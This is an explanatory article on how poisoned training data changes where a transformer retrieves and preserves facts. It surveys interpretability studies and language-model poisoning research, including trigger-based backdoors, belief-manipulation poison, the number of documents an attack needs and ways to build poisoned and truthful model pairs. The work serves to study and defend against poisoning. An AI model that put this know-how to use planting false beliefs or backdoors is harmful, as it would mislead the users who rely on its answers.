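# How poisoned training data changes where a transformer retrieves and preserves a fact

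## Background: facts, layers and poisoned training data

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. The facts it can state, such as that Paris is the capital of France, come from its weights rather than a database. Weights are the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted as the model trains on an enormous body of text. Some of that text is false, and if false statements about a particular fact appear often enough, the model may start to give the false answer. Planting such statements on purpose is a form of data poisoning.

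Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compute each prediction in a stack of layers, often several dozen. When a model answers wrongly, the true answer may never have appeared at any layer, or it may have appeared halfway through before later layers replaced it with the false one. Someone who only reads the output can't tell which happened.

### One prompt, layer by layer

A tokenizer first splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary. All five words are common, so most vocabularies have a single token for each. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the five matching rows become the starting vectors, one at each position in the prompt. The model also needs information about word order, which some designs add to these vectors and others add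 later.

The vectors are long. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly typical model, Gaperon, which has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position. Every layer does two things in turn:

- **Attention** moves information between positions. At the position of "is", an attention head compares a vector computed there (the query) with vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones (the keys). The better the match, the more weight that position gets in a weighted sum of further vectors (the values). This is how something about "France" can reach "is". A layer has many heads working in parallel.
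- **The MLP block** (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix. It can transform what has arrived at "is", but it can't fetch anything from "France".

Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole update, leaving out normalisation, as

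$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention added and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP block added. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions.

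Each layer in that formula only adds its output, so a fact can't be lost through a later layer deleting what an earlier one added. If an early layer has added a vector that favours "Paris", a later layer can only counter it by adding a vector that points the other way, or by adding so much else that the earlier contribution becomes small in proportion.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, the one above "is", to predict the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the entire prompt. *VISIT* (2023) describes the remaining steps. A final normalisation rescales the vector, a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result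 by their total, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit of 17 and "Marseille" has 13 (invented figures), "Paris" is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable.

This logit difference, true answer minus false answer, is the basic measurement in work on poisoned facts. A positive value means the model favours the true answer. If an answer has several tokens, the difference uses the first token of each answer. If $u_P$ and $u_M$ are the unembedding vectors for "Paris" and "Marseille", the difference is the dot product of $u_P - u_M$ with the normalised final vector. Before normalisation, the final vector is the starting embedding plus everything the layers added to it. If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, the logit difference is therefore a sum of separate contributions, some favouring "Paris" and some favouring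 "Marseille".

### Retrieving a fact and keeping it

A factual association is a link the model has learned between a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. The model stores this link in its weights whether or not anyone asks about France, but not necessarily in one identifiable place.

Retrieval is the step in which information that favours the true answer gets from the model's weights into the residual stream. Research on this step often uses country capitals as an example. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) uses prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of X is". It starts from an earlier finding that a model first forms an "argument" (here, the country) and then applies an implicit function that produces the answer.

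To answer correctly, a model must both retrieve a fact and preserve it. If "Paris" has a clear lead after layer 20 of 32, twelve more layers will still add to the vector. Preservation means that the information and the preference for the true answer last through those layers.

After a transformer retrieves a fact, its later layers must preserve it. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) relays an observation from earlier work that the last layers often barely change the residual stream, so the model settles its prediction earlier and mostly just passes it along. In those cases, the retrieved fact is preserved. But there may be exceptions, and extra training on false statements could teach the last layers to change the residual stream more.

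### What training on a false statement does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast general corpus, a stage called pre-training. They may later continue this training on newer or more specialised text to update the model or widen what it covers, which is called continual pre-training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used continual pre-training to feed models repeated false statements. They point out that freshly collected text always mixes verified facts with speculation, mistakes and coordinated misinformation. False claims can pull the weights away from what the model had learned if they recur often enough, even if they don't dominate the new data.

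Suppose the new text contains "The capital of France is Marseille". The training procedure takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to "Marseille" at that point and computes the loss, $-\log p$, which is large when $p$ is small. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The loss gradient pushes the logit for "Marseille" up in proportion to $1 - p$ and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. "Paris" had most of the probability, so its logit gets most of the downward push. One such step usually changes little, but thousands can change the model's answer.

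This calculation does not take into account whether a sentence is true. It also does not specify which weights should produce the final output, since the loss depends only on the output itself. Training could lower the loss by weakening the link between France and Paris, or by leaving that link alone and building up a contribution towards "Marseille" in later layers that is large enough to outweigh it.

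### False training text, backdoors and false prompts

A model that answers "Marseille" may not have learned a false fact in this way. People use "poisoning" loosely, and the same answer can have at least three causes.

**False statements learned in training.** A model trained on text containing a false claim can repeat it in answer to an ordinary question, so any user who asks about the fact may get the false answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with models trained on the same text with the true capital. None of the later prompts contained a special cue.

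In a **backdoor** attack, the attacker's documents pair a trigger, typically an odd string of characters, with a behaviour. The model behaves normally unless the trigger appears in the prompt. Without it, the model would still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so an ordinary quiz on capitals would not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned documents change the weights by adding a conditional behaviour, which may be unrelated to what the weights encode about France.

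**False text in the prompt.** A user, or a search tool attached to the model, may add a false claim to the prompt, for example that France has moved its capital to Marseille. The model may then answer "Marseille", but its weights don't change, and without the claim it answers "Paris" again. Attention carries the false answer from the other tokens in the prompt into the residual stream. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between attacks at training time and attacks at inference time, when the model is in use.

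Only false training text makes a learned true answer compete directly with a learned false one on an ordinary question. Results on backdoors or misleading prompts may still suggest methods, but we can't assume they apply to false training text.

### How little poison it takes

Three studies show why developers take poisoned training data seriously. They measured different things, and only one tested false beliefs about particular facts.

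*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports a belief-manipulation experiment on models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The poison had no trigger and consisted of chats in which an assistant gets a comparison wrong, such as saying that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Caesar. There were 50 factual pairs like these and another 50 that favoured one commercial product over a rival. For each pair the researchers wrote 50 questions, used 40 in training and kept 10 for the test.

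They then turned the models into chatbots using the two usual steps, supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did, for both facts and products. (A much smaller figure from the same work, 0.001%, is for a separate attack in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish.) Poisoning 0.1% of the training data may be feasible, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of one open pre-training dataset through Wikipedia alone.

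The experiment scattered the false chats at random through pre-training from the start, so no model learned the true answer from clean text before being trained on the false one. It shows that false beliefs can take hold and survive later training, but does not test whether they can replace true beliefs that a model has already learned.

In medicine, an even smaller amount of poisoned data had a measurable effect. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues at New York University and summarised by AHRQ PSNet, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset. The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 generated articles, and harmful content from the model rose by 4.8%, according to the result quoted by the journalist Tangermann in *Poison the AI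 Well*. Common open-source benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, the team's medical centre. However, the rate of harmful content counts bad statements of every sort, so a rise in it doesn't show whether a false fact replaced any particular true one.

Both of these studies express the dose as a share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether that is the right measure. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more clean text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained normal text followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish when the trigger appears.

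The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The test measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. Experiments with other backdoors, including one that switches the output from English to German, also suggested that success depends on the number of poisoned documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

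The experiment showed that 250 web pages can teach a model to produce gibberish after a rare string, but not that they can change a fact such as the capital of France. Clean text contains hardly anything that shows what should follow the rare string, whereas many true sentences support "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A false capital would have to outweigh those sentences on every ordinary question. Souly and colleagues wanted their models to behave normally without the trigger, so their success measure doesn't cover replaced facts. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

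Poisoned text can potentially enter training data through sources besides Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude that public discussion pages on the web are another plausible source.

### The same wrong answer twice

Two poisoned models could both complete the prompt with "Marseille", with the same final logit difference of −3, for different reasons. In the first, nothing that favours "Paris" ever enters the residual stream, and the layers together add 3 points for "Marseille". In the second, the middle layers add 5 points for "Paris", as they did before the poisoning, and the last few layers then add 8 for "Marseille". The numbers are made up, but the second pattern is plausible. In a quite different task, closing brackets correctly, *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces models' errors to faulty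 mechanisms that overshadow sound ones.

Two models that give the same wrong answer can differ internally, and the output alone doesn't show how. One may never retrieve the correct fact, while the other may retrieve it in earlier layers before late layers push the output toward the wrong answer. The difference matters for repair. Removing the late push might be enough to fix the second model. In the first, the association may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but not be retrieved with this prompt. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to intermediate layers, offers a first look at these differences, but its curves need careful interpretation.

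## How an unpoisoned model arrives at a factual answer

When an unpoisoned model correctly completes "The capital of France is", the computation that produces the answer happens at no fewer than two token positions, "France" and "is", and in different layers at each. Researchers learned this mainly by intervening in models as they ran and observing the effect on the answer. The basic account dates from 2022 and 2023. Newer work supports much of it but suggests that the process is much less tidy.

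### Causal tracing

Even a short prompt produces hundreds of vectors, one for each token position at each layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of these vectors matter when a model recalls a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

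1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researchers save every vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model now lacks most of the information about which building the sentence describes, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again, but at one position and one layer they put back the vector from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as normal.

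The indirect effect of a vector is the probability it wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector helped most at the final position in the last layers, as expected, since the model computes its output there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. At that subject token, restoring the vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss.

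They then tested whether MLP or attention blocks were responsible at that subject token. Restoring the output of a single block of either kind had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, with the best window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention blocks at the same token recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position. These locations are approximate because each window spans ten layers.

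Another experiment by Meng and colleagues supported the role of the MLP blocks. They restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. The middle MLP blocks therefore seem to add something that the low-layer vectors don't yet contain.

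From this they proposed that middle MLP blocks take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the final position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Not every fact follows the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" doesn't depend on the word "Electric". A large indirect effect shows that a vector contains enough information for later layers to recover the answer, but not that it contains the answer itself. For example, restoring the clean embeddings of all the subject tokens would bring "Seattle" back completely, but this only undoes the noise.

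### From the subject to the answer in three steps

Causal tracing finds vectors that matter but doesn't follow information from one position to the next. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by cutting connections between positions. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly.

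Their main tool, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. Attention uses a softmax to convert match scores into weights, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero. The researchers blocked attention across a window of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer could get through in the next.

Blocking the final position from the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from the other tokens, which express the relation, cost 35% to 45%, and the damage peaked in earlier layers. This order held whether the prompt mentioned the relation before or after the subject. Geva and colleagues combined these results with tests of individual blocks into a three-step account:

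1. **The subject vector gains information.** In the early layers, MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. **The relation reaches the final position.** Attention brings information from words such as "capital of" to the position above "is".
3. **Attention extracts the answer.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position use the relation to get the matching fact from the subject's position.

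To study the enrichment in step 1, they projected the subject vector onto the vocabulary and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's vector at layer 40 gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the share for the subject's starting embedding. Cancelling the early MLP blocks reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

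The vector therefore contains information for many possible questions. In the Space Needle prompt, the words "is in downtown" come after "Needle", so the vector at the end of "Needle" can't depend on them. The model computes the same vector there whether the rest of the prompt is about the building's location, height or architect.

For step 3, the researchers looked at what attention added to the final position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one layer's attention output had the eventual answer as its top token. The same was true of MLP outputs in 31.3% of prompts. Attention is therefore the main route, but this test doesn't detect that route in almost a third of correct answers.

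Extraction also changes the information it transfers. Just before extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject vector was about 1,000th out of about 50,000 vocabulary tokens, and attention moved it to first place. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the researchers found a head whose own weights map the subject to the answer. A factual association can thus lie partly in the attention heads that extract it, and false training text could change those heads without changing the MLP blocks at the subject's position.

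Geva and colleagues note that projecting onto the vocabulary gives only an approximate reading, especially in early layers. They also studied only correct answers, and a model may not reach wrong answers through the same three steps.

### Early attention in Qwen models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models with similar designs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the main tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their Qwen2.5 results are relevant here because Churina and colleagues also used Qwen2.5 in *Layer of Truth*.

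In causal tracing, early MLP blocks had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, early attention at the subject's last token also had a notably large effect. But freezing the most influential attention layer in its corrupted state reduced the average indirect effect by only 8%, while freezing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%.

Choe and colleagues suspected that information was bypassing the frozen attention layer, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. This time, removing early attention did substantial damage in Qwen2.5. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

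That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The final test counts how many of the model's top 50 output tokens are close in meaning to words that Wikipedia uses about the subject. A model that failed to recognise the subject would score badly even if all its facts were intact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similarly strong effect of early attention in GPT-J and explained it as the model combining the tokens of a name into one unit. The same explanation would fit Qwen2.5, with the MLP blocks still doing most of the processing after early attention has combined the tokens.

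### The relation takes effect before the subject

Geva and colleagues observed that relation information arrived at the final position first, but they didn't measure the gap in layers. Agarwal (2026) measured it in *Relation Before Entity*, using four models and eight kinds of prompt. Three kinds ask for facts (capitals, languages and chemical symbols), and the rest ask for things like past tenses and opposites.

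Agarwal took the vector at the final position of one prompt and put it into the same layer and position of another. For example, the receiving prompt might ask for the capital of France and the donor prompt for the capital of Japan. If the model outputs "Tokyo", the transplanted vector controls which country the answer is about. If it still outputs "Paris", the later layers have taken the country from the unchanged "France" position in the receiving prompt. The test finds the depth by which the final position no longer depends on the subject's position.

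A similar transplant tests the relation. The donor prompt now asks for the language of France, and the transplant succeeds if the model outputs "French". Agarwal counted either kind of information as active from the first tested layer where more than 40% of transplants succeeded, provided that the next tested layer also exceeded 40%. The last column below uses a threshold of 50% instead.

| Model | Layers | Relation active from | Subject active from | Gap | Gap at 50% limit |
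|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

Agarwal reports the gap as 10 to 16 "tested layers", but he tested only every other layer, so the figure is a difference in layer numbers and covers five to eight tested layers. The size of the gap depends heavily on the chosen limit, but the relation came first in every model at all four limits he tried, from 20% to 50%.

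To check whether "French" was simply copied from the donor, Agarwal used a donor prompt about the language of Japan and a receiver prompt about the capital of France. At the best middle layer, 79% to 86% of transplants produced the donor's relation applied to the receiver's country ("French"), and at most 11% produced the donor's own answer ("Japanese"). The donor's answer became dominant only in late layers.

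This result also supports the idea that a subject vector contains many facts. The receiving prompt was about France's capital, but the model could still retrieve a language from the "France" position once the final position contained a different relation.

The last main comparison used 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at the subject's position switched the answer to the donor prompt's in 90% to 100% of cases, while replacing the vector at the final position did so in about 2%. In late layers, replacing the final position's vector switched the answer in 88% to 97% of cases, and replacing the subject's did so in 2% to 4%. Agarwal calls this pattern deferred entity commitment. Information about the subject is available early at the subject's position, but it controls the output only after moving to the final position.

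He describes this as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge", but the early transplants can't quite establish that. If a vector for Japan replaces the one for France at layer 2, the remaining layers can still look up everything about Japan, including its capital. The high success rate therefore shows that the country's identity is present at layer 2, but not when the model adds Tokyo.

### Neurons that recognise an entity

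In at least one model, a single neuron can strongly affect how the model recognises a subject. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* and called them entity cells. A neuron here is one channel of an MLP block. It responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response.

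The researchers wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation against 399 general prompts and gave each neuron the score

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A high score means the neuron responds strongly and consistently whatever the prompt asks about the person. The researchers scored neurons for 200 well-known people, places and other entities, and took the top neuron for each. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search covered all 28 layers, but 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Most variant spellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2, and they saw similar stability for abbreviations of the FBI and for Paris in several languages.

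Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by multiplying their activations by a negative number. With a factor of −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12 on a normalised scale, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had this selective effect without making the model's output collapse.

In the reverse experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector of many entities, and activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five tokens included a correct answer 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron instead, and the same when they used the average vector alone.

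Some details limit what these effects prove. A negative factor makes a neuron add the opposite of its usual vector, which may disturb recall more than removing the neuron would. For the activation test, the researchers chose the best of nine strengths separately for each entity, and they acknowledge that this may make the result look stronger than it is. Some neurons also serve more than one entity. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy.

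The evidence was weaker in the other six models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions, kept nearly the same neurons as the base model. In the LLaMA, Mistral and OLMo families, the researchers often found candidate neurons but couldn't consistently confirm their effects.

### More than one set of layers can do the work

One early neuron can be enough to identify Obama, but retrieving a fact about him may take more than one layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how many layers the subject's vector needs. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, with 2,000 prompts for each that the model answered correctly.

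In the researchers' example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the answer is "German". They first copied Merkel's vector from one layer into all later layers at the same position, so that no later layer could develop it further. They counted the vector as ready at the earliest layer from which the model still answered "German". This layer averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen3, although some facts took until layer 15 or 20.

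Next they looked for layers they could leave out. They let only certain layers process Merkel's vector and filled the layers in between with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's vector. The search started at the embedding and each time jumped as far ahead as it could without changing the answer. In the worked example, a jump to layer 5 failed, a jump to layer 4 succeeded, and the next jump went to layer 8.

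These paths averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the embedding as a layer. One layer was rarely enough, but 33% of LLaMA's paths and 79% of Qwen3's skipped at least one layer.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the point where the vector was normally ready. In 80.1% of LLaMA cases and 82.7% of Qwen3 cases, they found a different set of layers that also produced the right answer. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen3. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could combine the start of the normal path with the end of the alternative one.

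The experiments also suggest that building the subject's vector and extracting the answer from it overlap. In many cases, later positions in the prompt evidently need information from the subject while its vector is still developing. The researchers gave the completed vector to all later layers but put the wrong person's vectors in the earlier ones. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen3 on 56.1%. If extraction began only after the vector was complete, the completed vector should have been enough.

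Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know whether models ever use the alternative paths in ordinary operation, and suggest that the paths may be leftovers from training. The depth of those paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the gaps by repeating the most recent correct vector instead of using vectors about the wrong person, the alternative paths ended three to four layers later on average, but path lengths hardly changed. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems a more reliable finding than the exact depth of an alternative path.

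### Is a fact in one place or many?

Meng and colleagues placed factual associations in the middle MLP layers, and Yona and colleagues found single neurons that give access to an entity. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". The groups disagree partly because they measured different things.

An entity cell for a person or place responds to the name whatever the question. A cell for "Obama" therefore can't hold one particular fact, such as whom he married. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as giving access to circuits that are spread out. Hochman and colleagues traced one fact at a time and worked with whole layers, so their method can't show whether a layer on the path contributes one neuron or thousands. Both sets of results would fit a model that recognizes a name with a few neurons and then processes it over several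 layers. Running both methods on the same model and names would test this directly. If this explanation is right, the layer with the entity cell should usually lie on the normal path.

The stronger claim, that tracing a fact shows where the model stores it, has held up poorly. Meng and colleagues supported it with ROME, a method that rewrites one association by changing a single MLP weight matrix. Their edits to the middle layers made GPT-2 XL give new answers, which proves that editing those layers works but not that editing other layers would work less well.

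Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing results with editing success for 652 facts in GPT-J. Edits did not succeed best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, as would be expected if tracing finds the stored fact. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual target in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative. Other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, also showed almost no relation between tracing and success.

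Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit at any of several steps can change the outcome because the subject's vector has to pass through all of them. Their experiments fit this explanation but didn't include any editing.

Hase and colleagues' result is directly relevant to poisoning because each of their edits replaced a true answer with a false one. Even if we knew exactly where an unpoisoned model retrieves "Paris", we couldn't infer where training on false text will store "Marseille", because the two answers may depend on different layers.

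Redundancy also complicates experiments that remove parts of a model. If removing a layer doesn't affect the model's answer of "Paris", the layer may be irrelevant, or another route may have taken over. A large effect is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the model needed that part under the conditions tested.

### A location needs a token position and a layer

According to Agarwal's measurements of Llama-3-8B, the vector at the token "is" in layer 14 already controls which relation the model applies, but has almost no effect on which country the model applies it to. The vector at "France" in the same layer determines the country, so specifying a location in the model requires both a layer and a token position.

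It is therefore normal, even in an unpoisoned model, for "Paris" to be absent at the final position in the first half of the layers. Logit lens readings often show the answer appearing late. The later it appears, the fewer layers remain that could overturn it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the subject takes effect at the final position only around layer 32 of 36, which leaves very few layers, compared with about twelve in Llama-3-8B.

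A poisoned model might never show "Paris" at the final position in any layer. Its early layers could have stopped adding the capital to the "France" vector. Or that vector could be unchanged, but attention heads at the final position could now extract "Marseille" from it. In the second case, the model still retrieves the true fact into the residual stream at the subject's position but fails to transfer it to the final position.

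Geva and colleagues found correct answers at an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject vector just before extraction, so "Paris" may not stand out at the "France" position even in an unpoisoned model. A better test than reading that position directly is whether an unpoisoned model can still get "Paris" from the poisoned model's "France" vector. Activation patching can test this, and weight grafting can do so at the level of weights.

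If the poison concerns only France, it is less likely to have damaged the relation step. Every question about a capital uses the relation "capital of", so damage there should also affect the answers for Japan and Egypt. If those answers remain correct, the damage is more likely to be in the "France" vector, in the heads that extract the answer from it, or in what later layers add at the final position.

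## Preparing poisoned and truthful versions of the same model

To compare layers, researchers need at least two versions of the same model, one trained on false statements about certain facts and one trained on true statements about them. If the versions also differ in the amount of training or the style of the text, a difference between their layers may come from those factors rather than the false statements. Most of the preparation therefore consists of choosing the facts, writing the texts and keeping everything else equal.

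### Choosing the facts and the false answers

The model should recall a fact before poisoning, since otherwise it has no true answer to lose. How often the fact appears in the pre-training text is a fair guide to whether the model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports better recall of frequent facts than of rare ones, a link that emerged early in pre-training. But testing the model on the fact is safer than relying on frequency.

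Churina and colleagues took most of their facts from General Knowledge Norms, a set of quiz questions from psychology research, and added items on mathematics, chemistry and translation. The full dataset covers 212 entities, each with a question, a true answer and a false one. They trained on only 52 of these to save computing time.

The facts are well established, but a model may still not recall them reliably. Before poisoning, one model answered "puck" when asked directly what hockey players hit back and forth. But it said "no" when asked whether the object is a puck, and when told to choose from four words, it answered "hockey stick", which wasn't one of the options. In one of their studies, Tian and Rizoiu set a stricter condition, proceeding only with sets of facts for which truthfully trained models preferred the true answer in at least 90% of comparisons and could also use it in a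 decision task.

Churina and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest false answers, then checked them by hand. They wanted answers that were credible but not too easily confused with the truth. Examples are Marseille instead of Paris, tiger instead of cheetah as the fastest animal, and 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold.

Every false text about a fact should give the same wrong answer. Suppose half of the new sentences name Paris as the capital of France and the other half name ten wrong cities equally often. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives Paris a probability of 50% and each wrong city 5%. Paris is then ten times as likely as any one wrong city, even though the model isn't biased towards true answers.

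*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows that comparing a correct answer with only one incorrect answer can be misleading. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When one rule produced all the errors, models with 3.5 million parameters scored the correct solution above the incorrect one in 47% of pairs. With ten such rules, they did so in 90%. Yet the correct solution's share of the probability, counted against every incorrect solution the rules could produce, fell from 48% to 39%. Results from models this small are weak evidence about how well a large model retains a fact it has already learned, but any comparison between two answers can mislead in the same way.

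False answers also change how often certain words appear in the training text. Text that calls Marseille the capital of France uses "Marseille" far more often than truthful text does, so training could make that word more probable after many kinds of prompts. In some experiments, Tian and Rizoiu avoided this difference in frequency by rotating the capitals among 12 countries. Each false capital was the true capital of another country in the set, so every city appeared as often in the false texts as in the truthful ones.

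### Varying the wording

A model trained only on the sentence "The capital of France is Marseille" might learn to complete that sentence without changing its answer to other questions about the capital. Churina and colleagues therefore wrote each statement in the style of social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts and academic prose. They also varied the question format, using direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and true-or-false statements. This gave them 147,884 texts for the 212 entities, or almost 700 each.

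Rewriting can accidentally make a false statement true. For the puck question, the planted answer was "ball", and one of the false news reports describes a street hockey tournament that uses a rubber ball. People do play street hockey with a ball, so this text hardly contradicts the fact that ice hockey players hit a puck.

The measured effect of poisoning also depends on how the test is worded and scored, so a single question format could make the same poisoning look almost harmless or almost complete. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 false statements about each of 12 capitals. The model asserted the false capital for six countries when asked to name the city, and for eleven when asked for a sentence about it. The count of six fell to one under a stricter scoring rule that accepted only the bare name of a city.

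### Measuring the preference between two answers

Accuracy only records which answer won. To find out by how much, Churina and colleagues use the difference between the log-likelihoods of the true answer $y^+$ and the false answer $y^-$ after a prompt $x$:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

The log-likelihood of an answer is a sum with one term for each of its tokens. For an answer of three tokens, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, it is

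$$\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \log p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The model receives each candidate answer as input and assigns a probability to every token in it, so it doesn't have to generate any text. A positive $\Delta LL$ means the true answer scores higher.

In an invented example, suppose "Paris" is one token with probability 0.4, while "Marseille" is two tokens: "Mar", with probability 0.2, and "seille", which follows "Mar" with probability 0.9. "Marseille" then has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so $\Delta LL$ is log(0.4/0.18), or about +0.8. If both answers are single tokens, $\Delta LL$ equals the logit difference.

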